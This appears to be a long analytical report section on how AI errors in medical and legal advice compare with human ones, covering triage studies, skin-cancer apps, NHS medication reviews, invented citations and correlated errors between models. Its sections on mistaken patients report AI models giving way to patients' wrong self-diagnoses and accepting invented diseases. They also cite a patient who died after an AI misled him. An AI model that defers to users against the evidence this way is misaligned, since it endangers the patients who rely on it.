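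These results are a strong reason not to rely on tests without users. Scores on medical exam questions barely predicted how well participants did, and simulated patients played by an AI got better results than the real participants. But the participants were acting out a scenario rather than describing their own symptoms, and all three models are now old. A newer chatbot that asked better questions could close much of the gap. The scoring was also strict, since choosing the emergency department counted as wrong when the doctors had chosen urgent primary care. Not all of the 56% or more who chose incorrectly would therefore have been in danger, although participants did tend to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

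More recently, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, giving 960 conversations that varied details such as the patient's race and insurance and whether relatives played down the symptoms (iatroX's *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies*). The advice treated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

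That figure is alarming, but it is a share of emergencies, not of users. If one user in 100 had an emergency, the same failure rate would affect about five users in 1,000. The figure includes cases in which the chatbot advised seeing a doctor later than the patient should, as well as any in which it advised staying at home. No members of the public took part, so the test doesn't capture the losses that Bean and colleagues found, and the rate could be higher in ordinary use. Sumant Ranji, a patient-safety specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks that human clinicians are still better at real triage (Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*).

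A chatbot or app can still help people more than a search engine does. In a study of 2,345 Americans, participants looked at photographs and histories of skin problems, and those who also saw an AI's suggestions identified the condition more accurately than those who used ordinary web search (Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026)). A third group saw suggestions that appeared to come from the AI but were prepared by dermatologists (ReachMD's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026)). This tested how much a nearly perfect AI would help. Accuracy rose further with the dermatologists' suggestions, but people's decisions about what to do next, such as whether to see a doctor, improved only modestly.

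### Skin-cancer apps

Skin cancer is a good subject for testing AI advice because a biopsy can usually show whether the advice was right. *AI-powered apps often fail to detect skin cancer, study finds* (Euronews, 2026) reports on a test of ten popular smartphone apps that use AI to assess moles, published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* on 1 December 2026. The researchers uploaded images of nearly 200 skin lesions with known biopsy results. No app could both find the cancers reliably and recognize the harmless lesions, and one missed all 20 melanomas, according to Khusainov (2026) in the Russian medical outlet Medical Insider. The images came from clinics, so the apps might do even worse with blurry photographs taken at home.

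A sample of 20 melanomas is enough to reject an app that misses all 20, but it is too small to justify approving an app. If an app caught 18 of the 20, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%, and at 68% it would miss nearly a third of melanomas.

AI can do much better than this with better images. DERM+, a medical device, detected 93.7% of melanomas in a study led by a researcher at Skin Analytics, which makes the device (Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026)). The images were taken through a dermatoscope, which magnifies the skin and reveals structures under its surface, and the lesions had already been considered suspicious. These two studies don't show how much of the difference is due to the software and how much to the images and the patients.

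Anriot and colleagues compared AI with doctors on the same skin cases, using results from 652 physicians and 1,117 cases collected between 2023 and 2025. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that the AI beat the less experienced clinicians but not the expert dermatologists. Whether the AI is better than a doctor therefore depends on whether the patient would otherwise see a newly qualified doctor or a specialist with a long waiting list.

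Even an accurate app may not help its users much. In a Dutch trial with nearly 20,000 members of a health insurance plan, researchers gave some of them free access to a skin-assessment app (MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps*). After a year, this group was no more likely to have a skin cancer diagnosis than the group without access, but it had made more visits to doctors about harmless lesions. Tests on stored images don't measure this effect of false alarms. The trial doesn't prove that the app misses cancers, because many people given an app may never open it, and a year is short for a slow-growing cancer.

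### AI in working clinics

Studies of real patients avoid artificial cases but are harder to control. Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) examined 461 visits to a virtual urgent care service in California, where an AI questioned patients before a physician saw them by video. Expert reviewers rated the AI's initial recommendations optimal in 77% of visits and the physicians' final decisions optimal in 67%. They considered 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful. The company that makes the AI funded the study. The visits involved common complaints such as coughs and urinary infections, so the results may not extend to more difficult cases.

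Korom and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant based on GPT-4o that commented on clinicians' decisions as they worked, covering nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, helped run the study. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. These are relative reductions, so if clinicians without the assistant had made errors in 20 of every 100 visits, those with it would have made errors in about 17. The result is evidence that a fallible AI can reduce clinicians' errors, but it doesn't give an error rate for the AI alone.

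### Legal research

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 questions to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest companies in the field. Between 17% and 33% of the answers, depending on the tool, contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. No lawyers answered the same questions, so the results don't show whether the tools make more errors than lawyers do. Vals AI, a company that tests AI systems, included lawyers in a comparison published in October 2025. The lawyers scored 69% overall, while the 2025 versions of ChatGPT and three specialized tools scored between 74% and 78%. These scores also reflect the quality of sources and clarity of presentation, so they can't be converted into error rates.

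## How AI mistakes differ in kind from human ones

An AI can make fewer errors than doctors on a fair test and still be more dangerous, because an error rate counts a trivial mistake and a fatal one equally.

Suppose a clinician and an AI advise on the same 100 cases. The clinician makes nine mild errors and one severe error, for an error rate of 10%, while the AI makes four mild errors and two severe ones, for a rate of 6%. But if a severe error counts ten times as much as a mild one, the clinician's weighted total is 9 + 10 = 19 and the AI's is 4 + 20 = 24.

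If a severe error counts *w* times as much as a mild one, the clinician's weighted error total is 9 + *w* and the AI's is 4 + 2*w*. The totals are equal when *w* is 5, and the AI's is higher when *w* is greater than 5.

| Weight of a severe error | Clinician | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 14 | 14 |
| 10 | 19 | 24 |
| 24 | 33 | 52 |

The people who design a test usually choose the weights. The last row uses the ratio from NOHARM, the benchmark built from specialist consultations. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot of software that drafts notes by listening to appointments, physicians rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. If a hospital added up such ratings, an error rated 5 would count five times as much as one rated 1, and the clinician and the AI above could tie. Patients, who suffer the harm, might prefer a different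 weight from either of these.

A committee that can't agree on a weight could set a separate limit for severe errors. It would still need a large test, since the difference between one and two severe errors in 100 cases could easily be due to chance. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, point out that if serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital has to review about 1,000 cases to expect ten examples.

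### Medication reviews on NHS records

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) examined how an AI fails on real patient records. They asked gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download, to find problems with each patient's medicines and propose solutions. The model could not look anything up.

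The records came from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England. The researchers picked 100 patients who met a recognized indicator of unsafe prescribing, 100 similar patients who met none, and another 100 who met none, half of whom the AI had flagged. They dropped 23 because of poor data, leaving 277. Patients with prescribing problems were much more common in this sample than in the general population.

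An experienced clinician graded the AI's work, first checking whether it noticed that a patient had any problem. If it did, the clinician checked whether it had identified all the problems correctly and, if so, whether it had proposed the right remedy.

| The 206 patients with a problem | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI noticed that something was wrong | 206 | 100% |
| AI also identified every problem correctly | 121 | 59% |
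| AI also proposed the right remedy | 71 | 34% |

The AI also correctly found no problem in 59 of the 71 patients who had none. In total, it was fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients, or 46.9%. Its sensitivity was 100%, but a doctor who followed its advice would often have treated the wrong problem or chosen a poor remedy.

The researchers found 178 failures, of which only 25 (14%) were errors of fact. The other 153 were failures to apply knowledge to the patient or the setting:

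- In 51, the AI was too confident about uncertain information, for example by recommending that a patient stop a specialist's drug without consulting the specialist.
- In 49, it applied a guideline without adjusting for the patient. It wanted to restart every heart drug that a frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier.
- In 30, it misunderstood how British healthcare works. One woman had prescriptions for two strengths of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because no single tablet contains her dose of 3.75 mg. The AI took the second prescription for a mistake, although its instructions had warned that doctors often combine tablets in this way.
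- In 23, it had the right goal but chose an unsafe way to reach it, such as stopping a drug at once when the patient needed to taper it.

An experienced clinician also estimated the harm if someone followed the faulty advice without checking it. About 48% of the failures would have done no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One could have caused severe harm. Under NOHARM's eight-to-one weighting, the 13 or so moderate failures would count for more than the 77 or so mild ones. Normand and colleagues acknowledge that a review of long-term medicines offers fewer chances for catastrophe than emergency care does.

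The study has weaknesses that could have made the AI look better or worse than it is. The clinician saw the AI's answers before judging each patient, which made it easier to miss problems the AI had missed. When the researchers ran the AI ten times on the same patients, it flagged 96% of the patients it had flagged at first, but left only 63% of the others unflagged. They calculated that fresh runs would have agreed with the clinician's first-step verdicts about 88% of the time, compared with the 96% they observed, and they attribute the difference to the influence of the on-screen answers on the clinician.

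The records contained no free-text notes, which might have explained some of the decisions that the AI questioned. The AI was also instructed to be decisive, which probably contributed to its overconfidence. No clinician reviewed the same patients unaided, so the 46.9% figure can't be compared with a human rate.

### Invented facts and sources

Some of the factual errors in the NHS study are hard to imagine from a doctor. The AI misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of a common angina drug, in three patients' reviews. It implied that the tablets contained the blood thinner clopidogrel in one review, were a calcium channel blocker in another, and were an opioid in the third. A doctor who didn't recognize the name would probably have looked it up.

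Inventions can be less common than omissions but more serious. Asgari and colleagues checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found an invention rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They judged that 44% of the inventions could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment, and that omissions were much less likely to do so.

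Invented references are the easiest AI fabrications to count, because a cited paper either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that papers in four large collections would include 146,932 invented references in 2025. They measured how much the share of references they couldn't trace had risen since chatbots became common.

Subtracting the earlier share mattered because automated checks often fail to find real papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) repeated an audit that had counted 939 invented references in 50 survey papers. Using bibliographies from the original source files, the new audit found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

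A more cautious audit in *The Lancet* counted only 4,046 invented references in biomedical papers published over about three years. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the share of papers containing at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The fake references were correctly formatted and often credited to real researchers.

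People also make mistakes with references, and earlier reviews cited in the *Lancet* audit found some error in about a quarter of those in medical journals. A wrong year or page number is usually an honest slip, but a person who makes up a whole paper has usually committed fraud. Professional norms for tolerating honest mistakes therefore offer little guidance on how many invented references to tolerate from a machine that has no intention to deceive.

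### Irrelevant wording and mistaken patients

An AI's advice can also change for reasons unrelated to the illness. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote medical cases to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound more emotional or less certain. They asked physicians and five AI models whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

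On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of physicians 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the cases were rewritten to make the patient's language more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, much more than the physicians' did. The rewrites might have accidentally changed the medical facts, so the researchers also separately analysed the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on average, and two other models lost 13 or more. Selecting cases this way guarantees that the physicians look steady, so the full set gives a fairer comparison.

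Clinicians are sensitive to presentation in other ways. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that clinicians changed their recommendations more than AI models did when researchers turned a written case into a conversation or a summary. Some of those changes may have been sensible, if the new format left out useful information.

A patient's own mistaken diagnosis may be the most damaging thing to include in a question to an AI. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) describes Joe Riley, a man with leukemia whose AI wrongly convinced him that he had a rare complication. He refused the treatment his oncologist recommended, even after two other doctors contradicted the AI, and died of the cancer.

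Researchers tested nine models on 1,391 cases. After each model gave its diagnosis, a program playing the patient insisted three times on a different, wrong diagnosis without mentioning any new symptoms. On average, the models switched to the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was a plausible alternative. When the patient disagreed without naming another disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis 65% of the time.

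Every model became less accurate on exam-style cases after an objection, although reconsidering could have corrected a wrong first answer. When models faced a plausible alternative, their accuracy fell by 11 to 32 percentage points. Doctors sometimes give in to patients too, and the researchers didn't test how often doctors would have done so on these cases.

### Easy cases and confident answers

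The same experiment included a test that should have been easy, in which the patient claimed to have a disease that didn't exist. Google's Gemma-3-27B accepted the disease in half of these conversations. Four of the seven models with publicly available weights accepted it more often than they accepted a real but unrelated disease. A medical student who could diagnose the original cases would surely have asked what the disease was.

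*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that people tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge. Someone who fails at calculus, for example, will probably fail at related problems and know that they are struggling. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI mistakes occur at seemingly random times, and that the AI is as confident in them as in its correct answers.

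In the NHS study, complicated patients were harder for the AI, as they would be for a doctor. Its average score fell from 0.83 for patients on up to four medicines to 0.65 for those on 15 or more. But an AI that handles a complicated patient correctly may still get an easy one wrong.

The evidence on confidence is stronger. Manoranjan and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and the models rated almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5. One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, abandoned 93.5% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 when the patient simply disagreed. The ratings carried some information, since every model abandoned diagnoses it had rated 5 less often than those it had rated lower. But when nearly every answer has a high rating, a reader can't use the ratings to tell which answers to check.

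### The errors that people make

Human errors depend much more than AI errors on the state of the person making them. Amoei and colleagues cite a survey of 6,695 physicians in which those with burnout or fatigue were more likely to report having made a major error. Physicians also give too much weight to diagnoses they have seen recently. Linder and colleagues found in 2014 that primary care clinicians prescribed antibiotics for respiratory infections more often as each morning or afternoon session went on.

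Haste makes such errors more likely. Near the end of a long shift, a doctor may hear that a man with chest pain moved furniture at the weekend, assume he strained a muscle, and stop asking questions. This is premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis before considering the alternatives. Professions know these weaknesses well and have developed safeguards against them.

| Human error | Common safeguard | Equivalent in AI |
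|---|---|---|
| Fatigue and haste | Limits on shifts, adequate staffing | None |
| Forgetting a step | Checklists, counting surgical instruments | Omissions, which were most of the severe errors on NOHARM |
| Premature closure | A second opinion | Fixing on an early detail, so that the order of the facts affects the answer |
| Variation by time of day | Breaks, scheduling | No daily pattern, but different answers to the same question |

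An AI's answers can vary considerably from one run to the next. Over the ten runs in the NHS study, an automated scorer gave highly consistent marks for only 14% of patients. A colleague might notice that a doctor looks exhausted, but a reader can't tell from a single AI answer whether another attempt would have produced a different one.

### Whether the differences are shrinking

Newer models are less likely to accept a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The two most recent models that Manoranjan and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, accepted an invented disease in 0% and 2.8% of conversations. They still adopted a plausible but wrong diagnosis in 10.7% and 15.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a plausible alternative, usually to a third disease the patient hadn't suggested. A test that counted only agreement with the patient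 would have missed most of these changes.

It's harder to tell whether newer models are less sensitive to wording, because all five models in Gourabathina and colleagues' experiment are old. The growing number of invented references doesn't show that models are getting worse, since many more researchers now use AI to write papers.

*Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026) predicts that clinical AI tools will increasingly be held back by failing to find relevant information in a patient's record, rather than by making things up. Their typical error would then resemble a busy doctor's oversight. One small study, *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, already points this way. Reviewers found 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries of patient records and 12 in clinicians' summaries, and labelled only one of the AI's errors an invention.

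People and AI also go wrong in similar ways on abstract puzzles. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied thousands of wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. They used an AI to search for short programs that would produce each wrong answer, and found them for about half of the answers.

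In both groups, these programs were often simpler than the correct rule or fitted only some of the examples. Some people apparently found a rule that worked for the first example or two and didn't check the rest, which is much like premature closure. The search looked only for small changes to a correct solution, so it was bound to miss the strangest errors. Though the study used coloured grids rather than medical cases, it is good evidence against treating AI mistakes as completely unlike human ones.

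The oddest failures therefore seem to be getting rarer in the best models. But a hospital can't assume this is true of the product it buys, which may use an older or smaller model.

### Why the usual checks may miss AI errors

The differences matter for professional norms because professions tolerate errors partly because they expect someone to catch many of them. Schneier and Sanders give the example of hospital staff who write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. Such checks work because people know which mistakes to expect. An experienced doctor can often recognize a colleague's mistake from having made the same one, and hesitant wording or an incomplete note may also alert the doctor.

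A fluent AI error may give readers no sign that something is wrong. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), and 75% of them considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. But the experiment didn't include similar errors in drafts by human colleagues, which busy doctors might also have missed, so it can't show that the AI's fluency was to blame.

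Peer reviewers have missed many invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analyzed 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by a leading AI conference, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Zhao and colleagues followed preprints, which researchers post before formal review, and found that 85.3% of the untraceable references remained when journals published the papers. Reviewers don't normally look up every reference, and peer review was not designed to catch these errors. A program can now look up references cheaply, and similar software could have checked what Monomil XL contains.

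Human review can work well when the errors are visible. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites research in which human checking reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice that something is missing. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* advises doctors to look especially for missing symptoms and social circumstances, and for plausible diagnoses that nobody mentioned during the appointment.

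The share of errors that people catch can matter more than the error rate. Suppose doctors make ten harmful errors in every 1,000 replies to patients and their colleagues catch six, so four reach patients. If an AI makes eight in the same number of replies but the doctors checking its work catch two, six reach patients. The AI would meet a limit set at the doctors' error rate, even though more patients would be harmed.

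One could object that the kind of error shouldn't matter, because a patient who loses heart muscle is no better off if the bad advice came from a tired doctor. Liu (2024), a physician who runs a digital health company, argues that hospitals should expect AI to be at least as safe as the average clinician, but not perfect. He points out that doctors already sign summaries written by trainees without checking the patient's chart themselves. He concedes that risk is harder to compare when an AI tends to invent details and a person tends to forget them.

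The objection is right that a severe error should carry the same weight whoever makes it. If a hospital could count every injury that occurred after all its checks, it could compare the totals without asking what caused them. But a committee has to decide before it has those totals, and knowing the kind of error helps it predict how many errors its staff will miss. It also needs to know the cause to prevent the next injury, since shorter shifts won't stop an AI from inventing a drug's ingredients.

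## Repeated errors and the value of a second opinion

A second opinion helps only if the second adviser is right in some of the cases that the first got wrong. This applies when a pathologist sends a puzzling sample to a specialist, or when a patient who has been told to have an operation asks another surgeon. An AI can give a second opinion in seconds, and one AI can also advise thousands of people. In both situations, a hospital needs to know how often the same error repeats, which an error rate doesn't show.

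### How often second opinions differ

In two studies covered by the review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50% and 57% of cases and changed it in 13% and 15%. Second opinions can differ more on treatment than on diagnosis. For patients with lung cancer, they differed from the first opinion on 9% of diagnoses and 37% of treatment recommendations.

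*Clinical value of second opinions in oncology* counted only new diagnoses that led to a change in treatment and would probably affect the patient's health or survival. It found 13 in 120 cases, or 11%. Five of the 30 patients with head and neck cancer received such a diagnosis, compared with one of the 30 with colorectal cancer.

Pathology review leads to important changes far more often in some studies than in others. In *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis*, specialists re-examined samples from the mouth and jaw, and in 59 of 138 cases (43%) their diagnosis differed enough to change the patient's treatment or outlook. In the oncology study, none of the important changes came from re-examining tissue, while five came from re-reading scans. Results can also vary widely for the same part of the body. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* found two studies that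 compared diagnoses, and the two doctors agreed in 53% of cases in one and 96% in the other.

These figures measure how often opinions differ, not how often the second doctor corrected an error. The pathology study treated the specialist's diagnosis as the right one. Patients who seek second opinions also tend to have unusual or stubborn problems. Of the 173 patients in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, only 15% had a diagnosis when they were referred. Half of the 173 had waited more than three months since seeing the previous doctor, and by then an illness may be easier to recognize. A second opinion given on the same day, based on the same information, would probably change fewer diagnoses.

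Breast screening comes closer to that situation. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reader or a discussion settles disagreements. Both radiologists see the same images at about the same stage of the disease, so the benefit of a second reading depends mainly on whether they overlook the same cancers.

### When two advisers are wrong together

Error correlation measures how much more often two advisers are wrong together than chance predicts. Suppose each has an error rate of *p*, and write 1 when an adviser is wrong and 0 when the adviser is right. The average for each adviser is then *p*, and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). If the error correlation is *r*, the covariance between the two is *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). The chance that both are wrong is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

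*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

The table shows the result for two advisers who each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 5% of the time.

| Error correlation | Both wrong | They disagree | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 5% |

If the two advisers' errors are uncorrelated, the second adviser is right in 95% of the cases that the first gets wrong. At a correlation of 0.5, that falls to just under half. As the correlation rises, the advisers disagree less often, so the second opinion becomes more reassuring even though it catches fewer errors. A hospital that judged AI checkers by how rarely they contradicted the first adviser would therefore prefer the least useful one.

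The correlation also affects what error rate a profession can tolerate in each adviser. Suppose a hospital wants two advisers to be wrong together in at most 0.5% of cases. Each can be wrong about 7% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 1% of the time if the correlation is 0.5. A rule that tolerates a 7% error rate because a colleague checks the work would be far too lax for an AI checked by a similar AI.

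A second opinion that catches more errors can also add false alarms. Imagine two radiologists who each miss 20% of cancers and wrongly suspect cancer in 10% of healthy women, in a programme that recalls a woman for more tests if either radiologist is suspicious. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4% of cancers but recall 19% of healthy women. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 for both kinds of error, they miss 12% of cancers and recall 14.5% of healthy women. A third reader can dismiss some of the false alarms, but may also dismiss a cancer that only one of the two had noticed.

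### One model advising many people

Correlation between cases matters too. If a hospital's doctors or its AI advise on 10,000 cases with a 1% error rate, the expected number of errors is 100, whether or not the errors are correlated. But the number in any particular batch of 10,000 can vary much more when they are. For *n* cases, the standard deviation is

√(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*]),

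where *r* is now the correlation between any two cases. With no correlation, this gives about 10, so the hospital would nearly always see between 70 and 130 errors. With a correlation of just 0.01, it gives about 100. Such a small correlation has so large an effect because 10,000 cases contain almost 50 million pairs.

The standard deviation doesn't show what a bad batch would look like, because many patterns of error have the same correlation. In one pattern, the AI makes about 90 errors in 99 batches out of 100, and about 1,090 in the remaining one. The average is still 100 and the correlation is 0.01. The bad batch might come after a laboratory starts reporting troponin in units that make the numbers a thousand times smaller, if the AI doesn't notice the change and reads the results of people having heart attacks as normal. A hospital that had tested the AI on a few ordinary batches would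 have measured an error rate of 0.9% and found no sign of this problem.

Doctors have habits too, so one doctor's errors are also correlated. Suppose 100 doctors see 100 patients each, with a correlation of 0.01 among each doctor's own patients and none between doctors. The standard deviation of the number of errors across all 10,000 cases is then only about 14, because a doctor with a bad habit can affect at most 100 people. But doctors share textbooks, teachers and guidelines, and a mistaken guideline can lead thousands of them to the same error. The difference between doctors and an AI is therefore one of degree, though it can be large.

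One could reply that the total harm over many years is the same either way, and that a shared fault has the advantage that someone can find it once and correct it everywhere. A developer may be able to correct a model for every user in a day, whereas persuading 100 doctors to change a habit may take months, and some will slip back. A thousand missed heart attacks are also easier to trace if they all have the same cause.

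This is a good reply where someone is looking for the fault. Suppose the troponin problem adds 100 errors a day. It causes 200 extra errors if staff find it after two days, and about 6,000 if they take two months. A hospital can compare the AI's advice with its patients' final diagnoses, so it has a reasonable chance of noticing early. The developer of a chatbot for people at home often can't make that comparison.

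A correction can also fail. In the study of medication reviews on NHS records, the AI misread a prescription despite instructions to avoid that mistake. A software update that removes one shared fault can also introduce another, so the developer has to retest the model after each correction.

### How often AI models make the same mistake

A hospital could try to avoid shared faults by asking a second model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different errors, using the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the figures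 were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company made more similar errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company made them. If this pattern continues, two highly accurate models will make few mistakes, but each will be a poor check on the other.

Models from different companies can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no stated connection between the two.

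The random-guess baseline makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Exam writers try to include a tempting wrong answer, and two students who had never met would often both choose it. The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is different from an error correlation. The formula above gives the chance that both are wrong. A second opinion leaves an error undetected only when both models are wrong and give the same answer. If they give different wrong diagnoses, the doctor can at least see that something needs checking.

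Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20% of applicants got no interviews at all, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Some of those applicants were surely unqualified, so errors don't explain the whole gap. But a patient who asks several chatbots the same question could similarly get what amounts to the same opinion from each.

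Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, directly measured the correlation between AI models' forecasting errors. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from each estimate to get its error. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

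Putting 0.77 into the formula for two medical advisers would be a mistake. If two forecasters each give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 70 points, even if neither reasoned badly. Any two sensible forecasters will therefore have correlated errors on events that nobody could predict. This should also affect human forecasters, so the lower range for people is some evidence that the models are unusually alike. However, that range comes from other research on different questions.

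### Whether hard cases explain the pattern

Two advisers can be wrong on the same cases simply because some cases are hard. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard, and each adviser is wrong on 1% of the easy cases and 41% of the hard ones. Each is then wrong 5% of the time. Even if nothing else connects their errors, both will be wrong in about 1.7% of cases, which is an error correlation of 0.3.

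Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, use this point to challenge earlier measurements, including those of Kim and colleagues (Garg worked on both papers). They analyzed essentially the same two collections of answers with a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. Adjusting for difficulty sharply reduced most of the apparent correlation and made some of it slightly negative.

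But the adjustment can also hide shared faults, because the only evidence of a question's difficulty is how many models get it wrong. If every model has the same gap in its knowledge, the analysis will label the questions in that gap as hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the models appeared unrelated. The correlation appeared once the researchers added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong.

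The researchers conclude that the data from the 71-model collection can't settle which explanation is right. In the larger collection, which has more varied models, they found two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to what the models were good at. They take this as evidence that some errors are genuinely shared.

If two advisers are both wrong in 1.7% of cases, the patient gets the same protection whether their errors coincide because the cases are hard or because the advisers share a blind spot. The cause matters to a hospital that wants to reduce the 1.7%, because replacing the second adviser can help with a shared blind spot, but if the case is hard for everyone, the patient needs another test or a specialist.

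Doctors also make mistakes on hard cases. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. Each person independently listed possible diagnoses, and a list counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three. Individuals were correct in 62.5% of cases. Pooling two people's lists raised accuracy to 75%, and pooling nine raised it to 85.6%.

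The improvement would have been much larger if errors were independent. Two people who are each wrong 37.5% of the time would then both be wrong in only 14% of cases, but the pairs were wrong in 25%. This implies an error correlation of up to about 0.47, though the true figure is probably lower because pooling can push a correct diagnosis out of the top three when only one person suggested it. Nine people with independent errors would almost never all miss the same case, yet the groups of nine were still wrong in 14.4% of cases.

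The assumption behind second opinions, that two advisers' errors are independent, is only partly true of doctors. A hospital shouldn't demand that an AI's errors be independent of the first adviser's, since no colleague could meet that standard. It could reasonably ask that the AI catch as many of the first adviser's errors as a second doctor would.

### Asking several models

Wu and colleagues tested AI checks on NOHARM, the benchmark of specialist consultations. They had a model review its own advice, had one model revise another's, and had one model combine the separate answers of several. Among teams of the same size with the same final model, those that included models from different companies scored 2.6 percentage points higher than those that relied on self-review. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because the models' errors are partly independent.

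The choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of companies. Some teams did no better than the best model working alone, and the gains depended on a strong model making the last revision. A weak reviewer can correct bad advice, but it can also spoil good advice, so a hospital could do harm by adding a second model without regard to its quality.

Asking the same model again in different words is also likely to be a weak check. On NOHARM, the correlation between results on altered versions of the same case was between 0.5 and 0.85. Some of that correlation must reflect how hard each case was, but it suggests that rewording a question will often produce the same mistake.

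*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on 100 written eye cases. The researchers formed three "councils" of four models each. The four models answered separately and ranked all the answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and then one of them wrote a joint answer. Another AI graded the results against answers written by eye specialists.

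| Council | Harmful answers, average of the four models | Harmful answers, council |
|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 22.5% | 10% |
| Faster commercial models | 31.8% | 16% |
| Openly available models | 38.5% | 22% |

The average of four models is an easy standard to beat, though, because a hospital could choose the best of the four. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers in 9% of cases on its own, but the council of faster models it belonged to did so in 16%. Discussion with the other models apparently led GPT-5.2 to abandon some good advice.

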